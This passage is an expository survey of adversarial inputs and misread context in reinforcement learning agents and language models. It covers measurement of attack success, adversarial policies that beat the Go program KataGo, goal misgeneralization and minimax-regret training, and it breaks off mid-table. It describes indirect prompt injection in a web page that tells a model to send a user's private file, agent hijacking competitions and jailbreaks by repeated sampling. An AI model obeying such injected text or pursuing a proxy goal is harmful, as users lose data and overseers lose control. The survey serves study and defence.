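# Adversarial inputs and misread context in reinforcement learning agents, language models and hybrid systems

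## The systems, the two kinds of failure and how failure is measured

Adversarial inputs and misread context are two ways an AI system with a good record can fail badly. An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses to make the system fail. In a game, the opponent's moves count as input too. A system misreads context when its input contains everything it needs for the right output but it gives some part of that input the wrong weight, which can happen without an adversary. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how one common type of neural network fails, describes superhuman benchmark scores alongside brittleness under small changes to the input. Much of this combination follows from how engineers build these systems and measure their performance.

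### How the systems learn and what they read

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action based on an observation. In a tiny game, the policy can be a table with one row per state. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on RL in games, explains that tables soon stop working because even a small black-and-white picture has far too many possible versions to store. Engineers therefore use a neural network, which has to generalise from the few states encountered in training to all the others.

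Reward often comes late (a chess game pays out only at the end), so many methods also learn a value V(s), an estimate of the reward that will follow from state s. One standard update, temporal difference learning, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R′ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state, R′ the reward for reaching it, α the learning rate and γ a discount on later reward. The old estimate moves a little towards what the next step suggests. Since the agent learns from the states it visits, it also has to explore. Plaat's example is a newcomer who finds a route to the supermarket and sticks to it, and so never discovers a shorter one. A common remedy is to take a random action some of the time, say one move in ten.

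In games, self-play can supply all the training experience. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaZero this way. A network starts with random settings. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. The finished game scores +1, 0 or −1, and training moves the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the search's choices. The updated network then plays the next games. Within 24 hours, AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and it lost none of the 100 games in a match against the champion chess engine Stockfish. But because it learned only from games against itself, positions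 that neither side played towards rarely came up, and training had little chance to correct the network's errors about them.

Language models learn from text, and most are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence using attention, which computes how much weight each position should give to the others and mixes in their content accordingly. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. A system's context is all the information it has available when it produces an output. This includes the instructions, documents and conversation so far for a language model, and the observed scene for a game agent.

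A language model receives all of its context as one continuous stream, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label a stretch of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool such as a web browser. The tags also indicate priority, so a developer's instructions outrank a user's message, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as commands. But the tags are part of the same stream, and models must be trained to respect them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, finds the same weakness in AI agents built on language models when their designs merge trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

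A hybrid system joins a transformer with reinforcement learning (RL) or with the control of a physical device. Tseng, McLean and colleagues built one by putting a transformer inside a Go program that learns from self-play (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Another is Jev, a language model trained with RL that writes no text and returns only a decision, such as a probability or one option from a list. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily an attacker can change those decisions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are also hybrids. The boundary between hybrids and language models is blurry, because developers also use RL from human feedback to finish training many chat assistants, which most people would still call language models.

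### Two failures that overlap

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as a modified input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. This definition suits images but works less well for games and text, where an attacker may produce something entirely new. A wider definition that covers any input chosen to make the system fail works better for those cases.

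An adversarial input to an RL agent can be a sequence of moves. In Go, for example, an opponent can steer the program into building a ring-shaped group of stones that it then fails to protect. An opponent trained to make one particular agent play badly is called an adversarial policy. For a language model, an adversarial input can be a web page with a hidden note, written as if by the user, that tells the model to send a private file to a stranger. The note is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model treat an attacker's words as instructions. This injection is indirect because the text arrives in material the model reads.

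In contextual misinterpretation, the context suffices for the right output, but the system misjudges what is relevant, who is speaking or what goal applies. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, ran to the end and generally ignored the coin. A language model would fail in this way if a user pasted in a colleague's email and asked for a summary, and the model wrote the summary in French because the email ended by asking for a reply in French.

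"Contextual misinterpretation" is a working label for a group of failures that may not share a cause. Researchers study them under names such as goal misgeneralization (Langosco and colleagues' term for an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal), role confusion (Ye and colleagues' term for a model that mistakes who is speaking) and shortcut learning.

The word "suffices" is also a problem. In the coin game's training levels, running right and fetching the coin earned exactly the same reward, so the agent had no way to tell which of the two its designers meant. The context suffices only for someone who already knows the goal. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere in it. This supports the same reading, since it suggests that the agent could learn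 to pursue coins but had no reason to in the original training.

The two failures overlap, as the following cases show.

| | The system misreads its context | The system fails in another way |
|---|---|---|
| **An attacker chose the input** | A language model takes a note hidden in a web page for its user's request | A Go program misjudges the safety of a group that its opponent lured it into building |
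| **Nobody attacked** | A game agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | A game agent heads for the coin but mistimes a jump and dies |

The top right cell is debatable because the Go program arguably misjudges which stones are relevant. The left column matters more for anyone defending a system. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, and they found this in a harmless conversation about gardening as well as in attacks. Keeping attackers out would not fix these misreadings, and an attacker who gets in can exploit them.

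### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

A claim that a system is easy or hard to break means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. An attacker with access to the weights (the numbers a network learns during training) can calculate which small change to an input pushes the output furthest towards failure. Few outsiders have that access to a commercial model, and NIST studies such attacks mainly because they test a system against a worst-case adversary.

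A black-box attacker can only send queries and see what comes back. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) separates attackers who also see the model's numerical scores from those who see only the final output. With scores, an attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came close and build on it in the next one. Gray-box attacks fall between black-box and white-box attacks. For example, Tseng and colleagues' attackers could run the Go program's network on any position but could not see its weights.

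Apart from what they know, attackers differ in how much of the input they control. Someone who plants text in an email or a web page does not change the user's request or the developer's instructions. Hu and colleagues distinguish an attacker who writes part of the material being judged, such as a note attached to an insurance claim, from one who can also edit the answer options. Anyone who can email a person whose assistant reads the inbox can control part of the input.

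Studies also differ in how much effort they allow attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* grants them large computing resources because it tests whether a defence can hold at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Ye and colleagues allowed their main attack one message and no revision. Any successful attack shows that a defence can break, and one that succeeds under strict limits also shows that breaking it is easy.

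An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the system or defence it faces. In CAISI's test of one agent, tailoring raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a system other than the one it was made for. Adversarial training means training a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

### Average and worst case

Suppose a system can face 1,000 cases and gets 950 of them right. If users present these cases at random, it is right 95% of the time. This is its clean performance, the score on ordinary inputs with no attack. An attacker who can choose the case needs only one of the 50 failures and can present it every time, which reduces the score to zero.

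The score c(x) is 1 if the system is right on case x and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is the sum of c(x) over all cases divided by 1,000, which gives 0.95. The worst-case score is the smallest c(x) among the cases the attacker can present, which is 0. Raising the number of correct cases from 950 to 990 lifts the average to 0.99 but leaves the worst-case score at 0. The improvement does make failures take longer to find. An attacker with no information who tries 50 cases at random (repeats allowed) finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.95^50, about 92%, against the first system, and about 39% against the improved one. An attacker with better information needs far fewer tries.

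Worst-case performance depends on the threat model as well as the system, because the threat model specifies which cases the attacker can reach. If the attacker could reach only 200 of the cases, and all 200 were among the 950, the worst-case score would be 1.

Outside invented examples, nobody has a full list of cases. Researchers report performance under the strongest attack they found, and true worst-case performance is as bad or worse. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues also ask how much computing an attacker needs. They had found that Go programs far above human strength lose most of their games to adversaries trained with a small fraction of the computing used to train the programs.

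### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, that chance is 98%.

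Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method of getting a model to comply with harmful requests and 31% for a rival method. But their method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. Repetition alone is thus a strong attack. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

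*The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that an attack's measured success rate can drop sharply when the attack must succeed in more repeated trials to count. For example, an attack that works 80% of the time has a measured rate of 11% if all ten trials must succeed, but practically 100% if one success in ten is enough.

When several kinds of attack are tried on each question, the risk can look very different depending on which figure is reported. Hu and colleagues used twelve methods against Jev. The attacks overturned 46.3% of correct decisions when each pairing of a question with a method was counted separately, but at least one method worked on 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 92.9% without attack to 53.8% under attack.

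Deciding what counts as a success causes trouble as well. An edit may change the correct answer, in which case a changed output is no failure. Hu and colleagues removed such edits, and the measured success rate of one method, which adds answer options that are almost right, came out at 8.3% instead of 38.4%. Where software judges the outputs, its errors leak into the rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

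TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on each, one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

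A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Any figure for performance under attack should therefore appear alongside one for performance without an attack.

### Kinds of evidence

Controlled experiments change one thing at a time and can show what causes a failure, though only in the settings tested. Public competitions draw on more ingenuity than a single team has. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people hijacked all 13 models at least once. Competitions prove that working attacks exist, but their success rates depend on who took part and how hard they tried. Measurements inside a network can show how it represents a piece of text, which its output alone cannot, but only an intervention can show that the representation drives the behaviour. Mathematical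 proofs cover every attack that meets their assumptions, but those assumptions may not fit a real product. Reports from systems in use show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but they usually don't count unsuccessful attempts. Tests of protections measure resistance to the attacks the testers thought of, so a good result may mean only that nobody has yet adapted an attack to the protection.

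## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

Researchers first attacked RL agents with a technique from image recognition, where a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier misidentify an object. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried it on agents that play four Atari games from the screen image. They trained the agents with three learning algorithms, froze them, and altered each image before the agent received it.

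### Small changes to observations

The attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would make the agent's preferred action look worse, and shifts the pixel that way. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifts of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. Ordinary 8-bit images cannot record a difference that small, so the attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the system after it receives the image. When Huang and colleagues concentrated the same total change on a few pixels, the attack became visible but did more damage. In Pong, it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

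An attacker without access to the agent's weights can train a second agent on the same game, calculate the input changes that would mislead it, and apply them to the first agent's inputs. In experiments, these attacks did less damage than those that used the agent's own weights, and less still when the two agents had learned with different algorithms, but the damage was still substantial in most games.

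These experiments treat an agent much like an image classifier, one frame at a time. A wrong action also changes what happens next, however. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this into a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each step and a probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The new model adds an adversary ν that shows the agent a false state ν(s) in place of s. The adversary may choose only from a set B(s) of permitted states, for instance all readings within a sensor's margin of error. The value of a policy π under this attack is

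Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The agent picks its action from ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car with a GPS error drives into a wall because it plans a route that would be safe from its apparent position.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well as any policy that involves chance. This can fail when an adversary misreports the states. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary makes the normally best policy take the wrong action in every state and earn nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns something because its actions do not depend on what it sees. No policy in this example is best in every state.

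They also prove an upper limit on the damage. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. (Total variation distance is the biggest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of actions.) The attack then lowers the value by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size. This limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front of D is about 19,800 R_max, whereas no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 R_max, so the theorem is informative only when D is below about 1%. But it does suggest what to train for, namely an agent whose actions barely change when its observations barely change.

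Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for such changes to three standard learning algorithms. They compared the resulting agents with agents from ordinary training and from simple adversarial training, in which the agent trains on attacked observations. The table shows average rewards in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and for two simulated legged robots that learn to move.

| Task | Training | No attack | Strongest attack tried |
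|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary | 21 | −21 |
| Pong | Half of the frames attacked | 10.1 | −21 |
| Pong | With the penalty | 21 | 21 |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 |
| Hopper | Half of the steps attacked | 174 | 42 |
| Hopper | With the penalty | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Half of the steps attacked | 234 | 98 |
| Humanoid | With the penalty | 6,624 | 6,074 |

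Simple adversarial training did worse than no defence, and the two robots hardly learned to move. The penalty worked much better, though Hopper still lost 60% of its reward under attack.

These figures can overstate robustness if the attacks are weak. An ordinarily trained agent for another simulated robot, Walker2d, scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under an older attack and 914 under one of Zhang and colleagues' new attacks. Judged by the older attack alone, the agent would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

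### Opponents in a shared environment

Anyone who wants to edit an agent's pixels or sensor readings needs access to the system. A rival player doesn't. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) separates the two settings: an opponent takes actions that change the environment itself, and the victim's observations change as a consequence. (It also sets apart attacks that tamper with rewards during training.)

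*Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, demonstrated attacks of this kind in four simulated contests between two robots: a penalty shoot-out between humanoids, a game in which a humanoid had to get past its opponent, sumo wrestling between humanoids, and sumo wrestling between four-legged robots. The adversaries learned to beat victim agents that another team had trained through self-play and released.

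The victims played below human level, so this result might not hold for stronger agents. The contests also made the attacker's task easier. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an adversary in these contests can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements.

### How an adversary beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the reply on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search. Go programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Without search, the 2022 network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

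The adversary is a smaller network that starts from random settings and plays only against a frozen copy of KataGo. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play can use its own network because it is its own opponent. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Because an untrained adversary would lose nearly every game against the full program, training starts with an early version of KataGo and moves to later versions, and to more search, whenever the adversary wins often enough. During games, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

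The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo uses, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones stand in it. The adversary left stones in an area that KataGo otherwise controlled, and when KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Because critics could dismiss these wins as a dispute over scoring, Wang and colleagues blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, which left its strength about the same. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

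The second attack concerns whether stones live or die, which is basic to Go. A player captures a group of connected stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a cyclic group, a ring of connected stones around a few of the adversary's own, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which have few empty points next to them and cannot be defended, but it fails to do so in time. The adversary then fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it.

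This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched 2022 network, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

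The adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, since an adversary that played excellent Go would also beat amateurs. Other strong Go programs share the weakness, and human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several of them consistently without help from a computer.

So the reply about weak victims fails. KataGo was far above human level and lost to an opponent that an amateur could beat.

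### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions with cyclic groups, and he later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these networks and tried two defences of their own. All the adversaries in the table search with 600 visits per move. The last column gives the compute used to train each adversary as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

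| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022 network, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
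| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
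| Transformer network | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The hand-made positions taught KataGo to handle the rings it had studied, but new adversaries found rings of other shapes. One of them also found the gift attack, which is unrelated to rings. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network's input even marks the moves that this rule forbids. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the gift attack and one of the new cyclic attacks to KataGo's training, but by May another cyclic adversary was winning 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

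Tseng and colleagues' own adversarial training ran for nine rounds. In each round, the victim learned to beat the latest adversary, which it faced in 18% of its training games, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. The victims soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary they were training against, and they kept their resistance to the older ones. To test the final victim, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary that had never trained against the intermediate victims. It found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, a search setting at which the victim plays well above human strength. The variants of the attack look much alike to a person and are equally easy for a person to stop.

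The nine rounds gave the hardened network some protection. The fresh adversary won only 4% of games when the network searched 4,096 positions per move, and training the adversary against more search began to require a lot of compute. But the hardened network had become worse at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of games to the 2022 network it started from when both searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test an explanation suggested by KataGo's developer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods. The developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. In a transformer, every point on the board can draw directly on every other point. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch through self-play. It reached the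 level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer then lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary while using twice that much search. Even the original adversary, with no adaptation, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The figure of 467% in the table is high because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's total includes 2,223 GPU-days for training the original adversary and about 409 more for adapting it. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that attacks take little compute, but it is good evidence that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only cause.

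That leaves self-play as the most likely cause, because an opponent with the same weakness rarely exposes it. But all three defences kept self-play, so these experiments cannot confirm this. Tseng and colleagues also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attacks.

They also propose a standard for robustness that doesn't depend on win rates. A system is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could never take over a decision and reliably get a substantially better result. Every defended network fails this test, because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring or keep the two stones that KataGo gives away.

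### Other two-player games

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than a perfectly safe policy (a Nash equilibrium strategy) would against its own. A successful adversary, such as those in the Go experiments, gives a lower limit on the exploitability of the policy it beats.

Ideal versions of self-play converge to the equilibrium, but KataGo evidently did not. Other learning methods aim for the equilibrium more directly, and Tseng and colleagues mention these methods' successes in poker and the board game Stratego as reason for hope. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, develops one such method, Nash-DQN, and a variant that includes an exploiter, an opponent that learns to take advantage of the main agent. Ding also examines how hard it is to exploit agents trained for a two-player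 fighting game. The exploiter variant builds the adversary into training, much like the nine rounds in Go. In those rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

Another attack removes some of the victim's available actions without changing its opponent. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained agents on versions of Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds and three possible actions. An adversary network then learned which action to remove in which situation. In the largest version, where the victim can distinguish 5,531 situations, the agent's average result per hand was −0.09 with all actions available, −0.63 when actions were removed at random, and −3.00 when the adversary chose which to remove.

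The adversary did more damage than random removal because of which situations it targeted, not how many. In the smallest version of Leduc, Kujur ran a control in which random removal affected exactly as many situations as the adversary did. The average result was −1.03 with random removal and −2.32 with the adversary, a factor of about 2.2, the same as without matching. The factor grew with the size of the game, to 4.8 in the largest version. The effect also appeared outside poker. In a small grid game where the agent must reach a goal before a pursuer catches it, the average reward fell from 0.70 to 0.04 with random removal and to −0.58 with targeted removal. Always removing the same action, "up", made no difference, because the agent took another route.

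Kujur attributes the results to a weakness in self-play agents, but the Go games are stronger evidence of such a weakness. KataGo failed to play a good move that was available, whereas Kujur's agents had the good move taken away. Even a perfect player would do worse if its best option were removed at the worst moment. The agents also failed to recover after training for another 10,000 hands with the actions missing, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the altered game. The threat model also assumes a strong adversary that controls which actions the software offers, which fits a compromised platform or a failing motor better than a rival player. When Kujur hid the victim's private card from the adversary, its removals still did more damage than random ones (−1.71 against −0.98).

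### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can fail without being attacked. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach the end of the level ignored a coin it could have collected. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training permits this kind of failure and when it prevents it.

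The simplest example is a mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in most training mazes. The true goal is to reach the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as long as the cheese is there. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing levels, because a mouse that heads for the corner usually misses the cheese.

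Suppose that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, meaning that the cheese is not in the corner. If we ignore the discount on late rewards and assume that the mouse never runs into the cheese by accident, a mouse that always goes for the cheese averages a reward of 1.00, and one that always goes for the corner averages 0.99. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce either mouse. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the first mouse earns 1 and the second earns 0.

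The first theorem generalises this. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return there by more than C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use. The theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, then one of the policies that training might find pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls short of the best true return by more than βC on average. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no return in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε.

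The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the return the agent gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the levels. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and the regret would rise from 0.01 to 1. According to the theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best true return in use, whatever mix of the available levels it meets. This is because the agent sees which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε under any mix of levels.

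The guarantee depends on several conditions. The adversary has to find the worst levels, and the bound weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. The guarantee is also weaker for an agent that cannot see the whole level. Training must be able to produce distinguishing levels, although nobody has to know in advance which ones they are. The reward must also be correct in those levels. This is easy to meet in a maze, where the program records the cheese's location. Where people have to judge what counts as success, they are most likely to make mistakes in the rare situations that matter here.

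Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents with α between 0.001% and 10%, plus 0 and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced agents that sought the corner until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In a second task, with the cheese usually on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent the failure. They note that Langosco and colleagues had prevented it in the coin game with 2%. The threshold evidently depends on the task.

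The minimax regret experiments used two existing methods that approximate the adversary. One stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains the agent on them again. The other also randomly edits these levels. In the corner maze, both methods produced correct behaviour at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. The editing method did so in all three tasks and at every α above zero, provided it could calculate the exact best return for each level.

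Such a calculation is rarely possible in practice, so researchers usually substitute the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, this substitute made the editing method perform worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely achieved high returns by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated regret there and neglected the levels it needed. The theorem describes an ideal adversary, but the available ones depend on estimates that can fail in this way.

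### Goals that survive later training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents on one task at a time, but many systems go through several stages of training with different aims. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what agents retain from the earlier stages. The agents searched mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs with 100 runs per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first.

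The agents chose fairly consistently between two unfamiliar objects, although their training did not specify how to choose. When each object was given a single score per agent, the scores predicted about 90% of the clear preferences in pairs left out of the calculation. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. Agents trained in two stages continued to favour features of their first object, even when the second object shared neither its colour nor its shape.

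Brown and Young use a small model to explain the most interesting result, which concerns objects that share a feature. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a target value. In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn and start at 0. The target in this example is 4.

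- An agent trained on a red cross ends with red at 2 and cross at 2.
- An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross has all four features at 2, so the old goal survives intact.
- An agent trained first on a red diamond starts the second stage with red at 2. The red cross is already worth 2, so training adds only 1 to each of its features, and the agent ends with red at 3, diamond at 2 and cross at 1.

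In the last case, the agent has learned to fetch red crosses but hardly values crosses. If the two stages are reversed, cross ends at 2 and diamond at 1. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the trained agents. A shared feature gained value, the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have, and the order of the stages mattered.

The full model, with 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, correctly predicted 87.7% of the clear preferences. A version that used only the last stage of training predicted 77.3%, and one that used both stages but not their order predicted 87.1%. Training history therefore matters a good deal, while the order of the stages has a real but small effect overall. All the agents used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and each trained only once, from a single random start. The preference for shape over colour probably reflects that type of network.

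### From games to other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an easy case for robustness. The programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature, so learning to resist attacks is part of learning to play. The defenders also knew which attack to expect. The researchers argue that if robustness fails even here, it will be harder to achieve in open-ended settings.

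The Go results refute the idea that an agent with enough average skill will also be robust in the worst case, since one clear counterexample is enough to do so. They also show that a defence can work perfectly against the attack it was built for and fail against a slight variation of it.

Other parts are less convincing. A game lasts hundreds of turns, and Wang and colleagues put the number of possible positions at around 10^172, even though there are few legal moves on any one turn. Tseng and colleagues' hardened network lost two thirds of its games to its undefended predecessor, although they say that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness. More training might have closed that gap, but the defence as they ran it weakened the network's ordinary play.

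Go also favours the attacker in ways that the argument leaves out. The victim's network stays fixed, and the attacker can run it at will and play against it for thousands of GPU-days. A company that offers its system only over the internet can limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and change the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning. Mistakes in Go are also hard to recover from, because the loss of one large group decides the game. A system that can undo a mistake or ask for help might survive a similar lapse.

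If KataGo fails because it has only played itself, a model trained on text from millions of people would not necessarily have the same weakness, though it may have others. Win rates from Go are therefore weak evidence of how often attacks on language models or robots will succeed.

The percentages in the maze experiments come from small grids and small networks, but the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes only that a system is trained for average reward, that a proxy goal usually agrees with the true one, and that training stops slightly short of the optimum. These conditions are common far outside mazes. The theorem proves only that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. How often it does so depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

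## Experiments on language models given irrelevant, misleading or scattered information

Like the coin and maze agents, language models can fail with no opponent present. To test for this, researchers take a question that a model usually answers well and change what surrounds it, how it is delivered or how its wording looks, while trying to keep the right answer the same.

### Irrelevant material

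In 2023, Shi and colleagues published GSM-IC, a set of grade-school math problems with irrelevant information added. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) recount in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* that the additions substantially lowered models' accuracy.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test of seven models that reason in writing before they answer. Its 2,766 questions come from eleven existing datasets and cover answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, using software tools, and what the paper calls alignment, which includes a test of social bias. Each model was given each question alone, then with a random document, with a random chat history, and with text that seems relevant to the question but doesn't help to answer it. The table shows average scores out of 100.

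| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike text |
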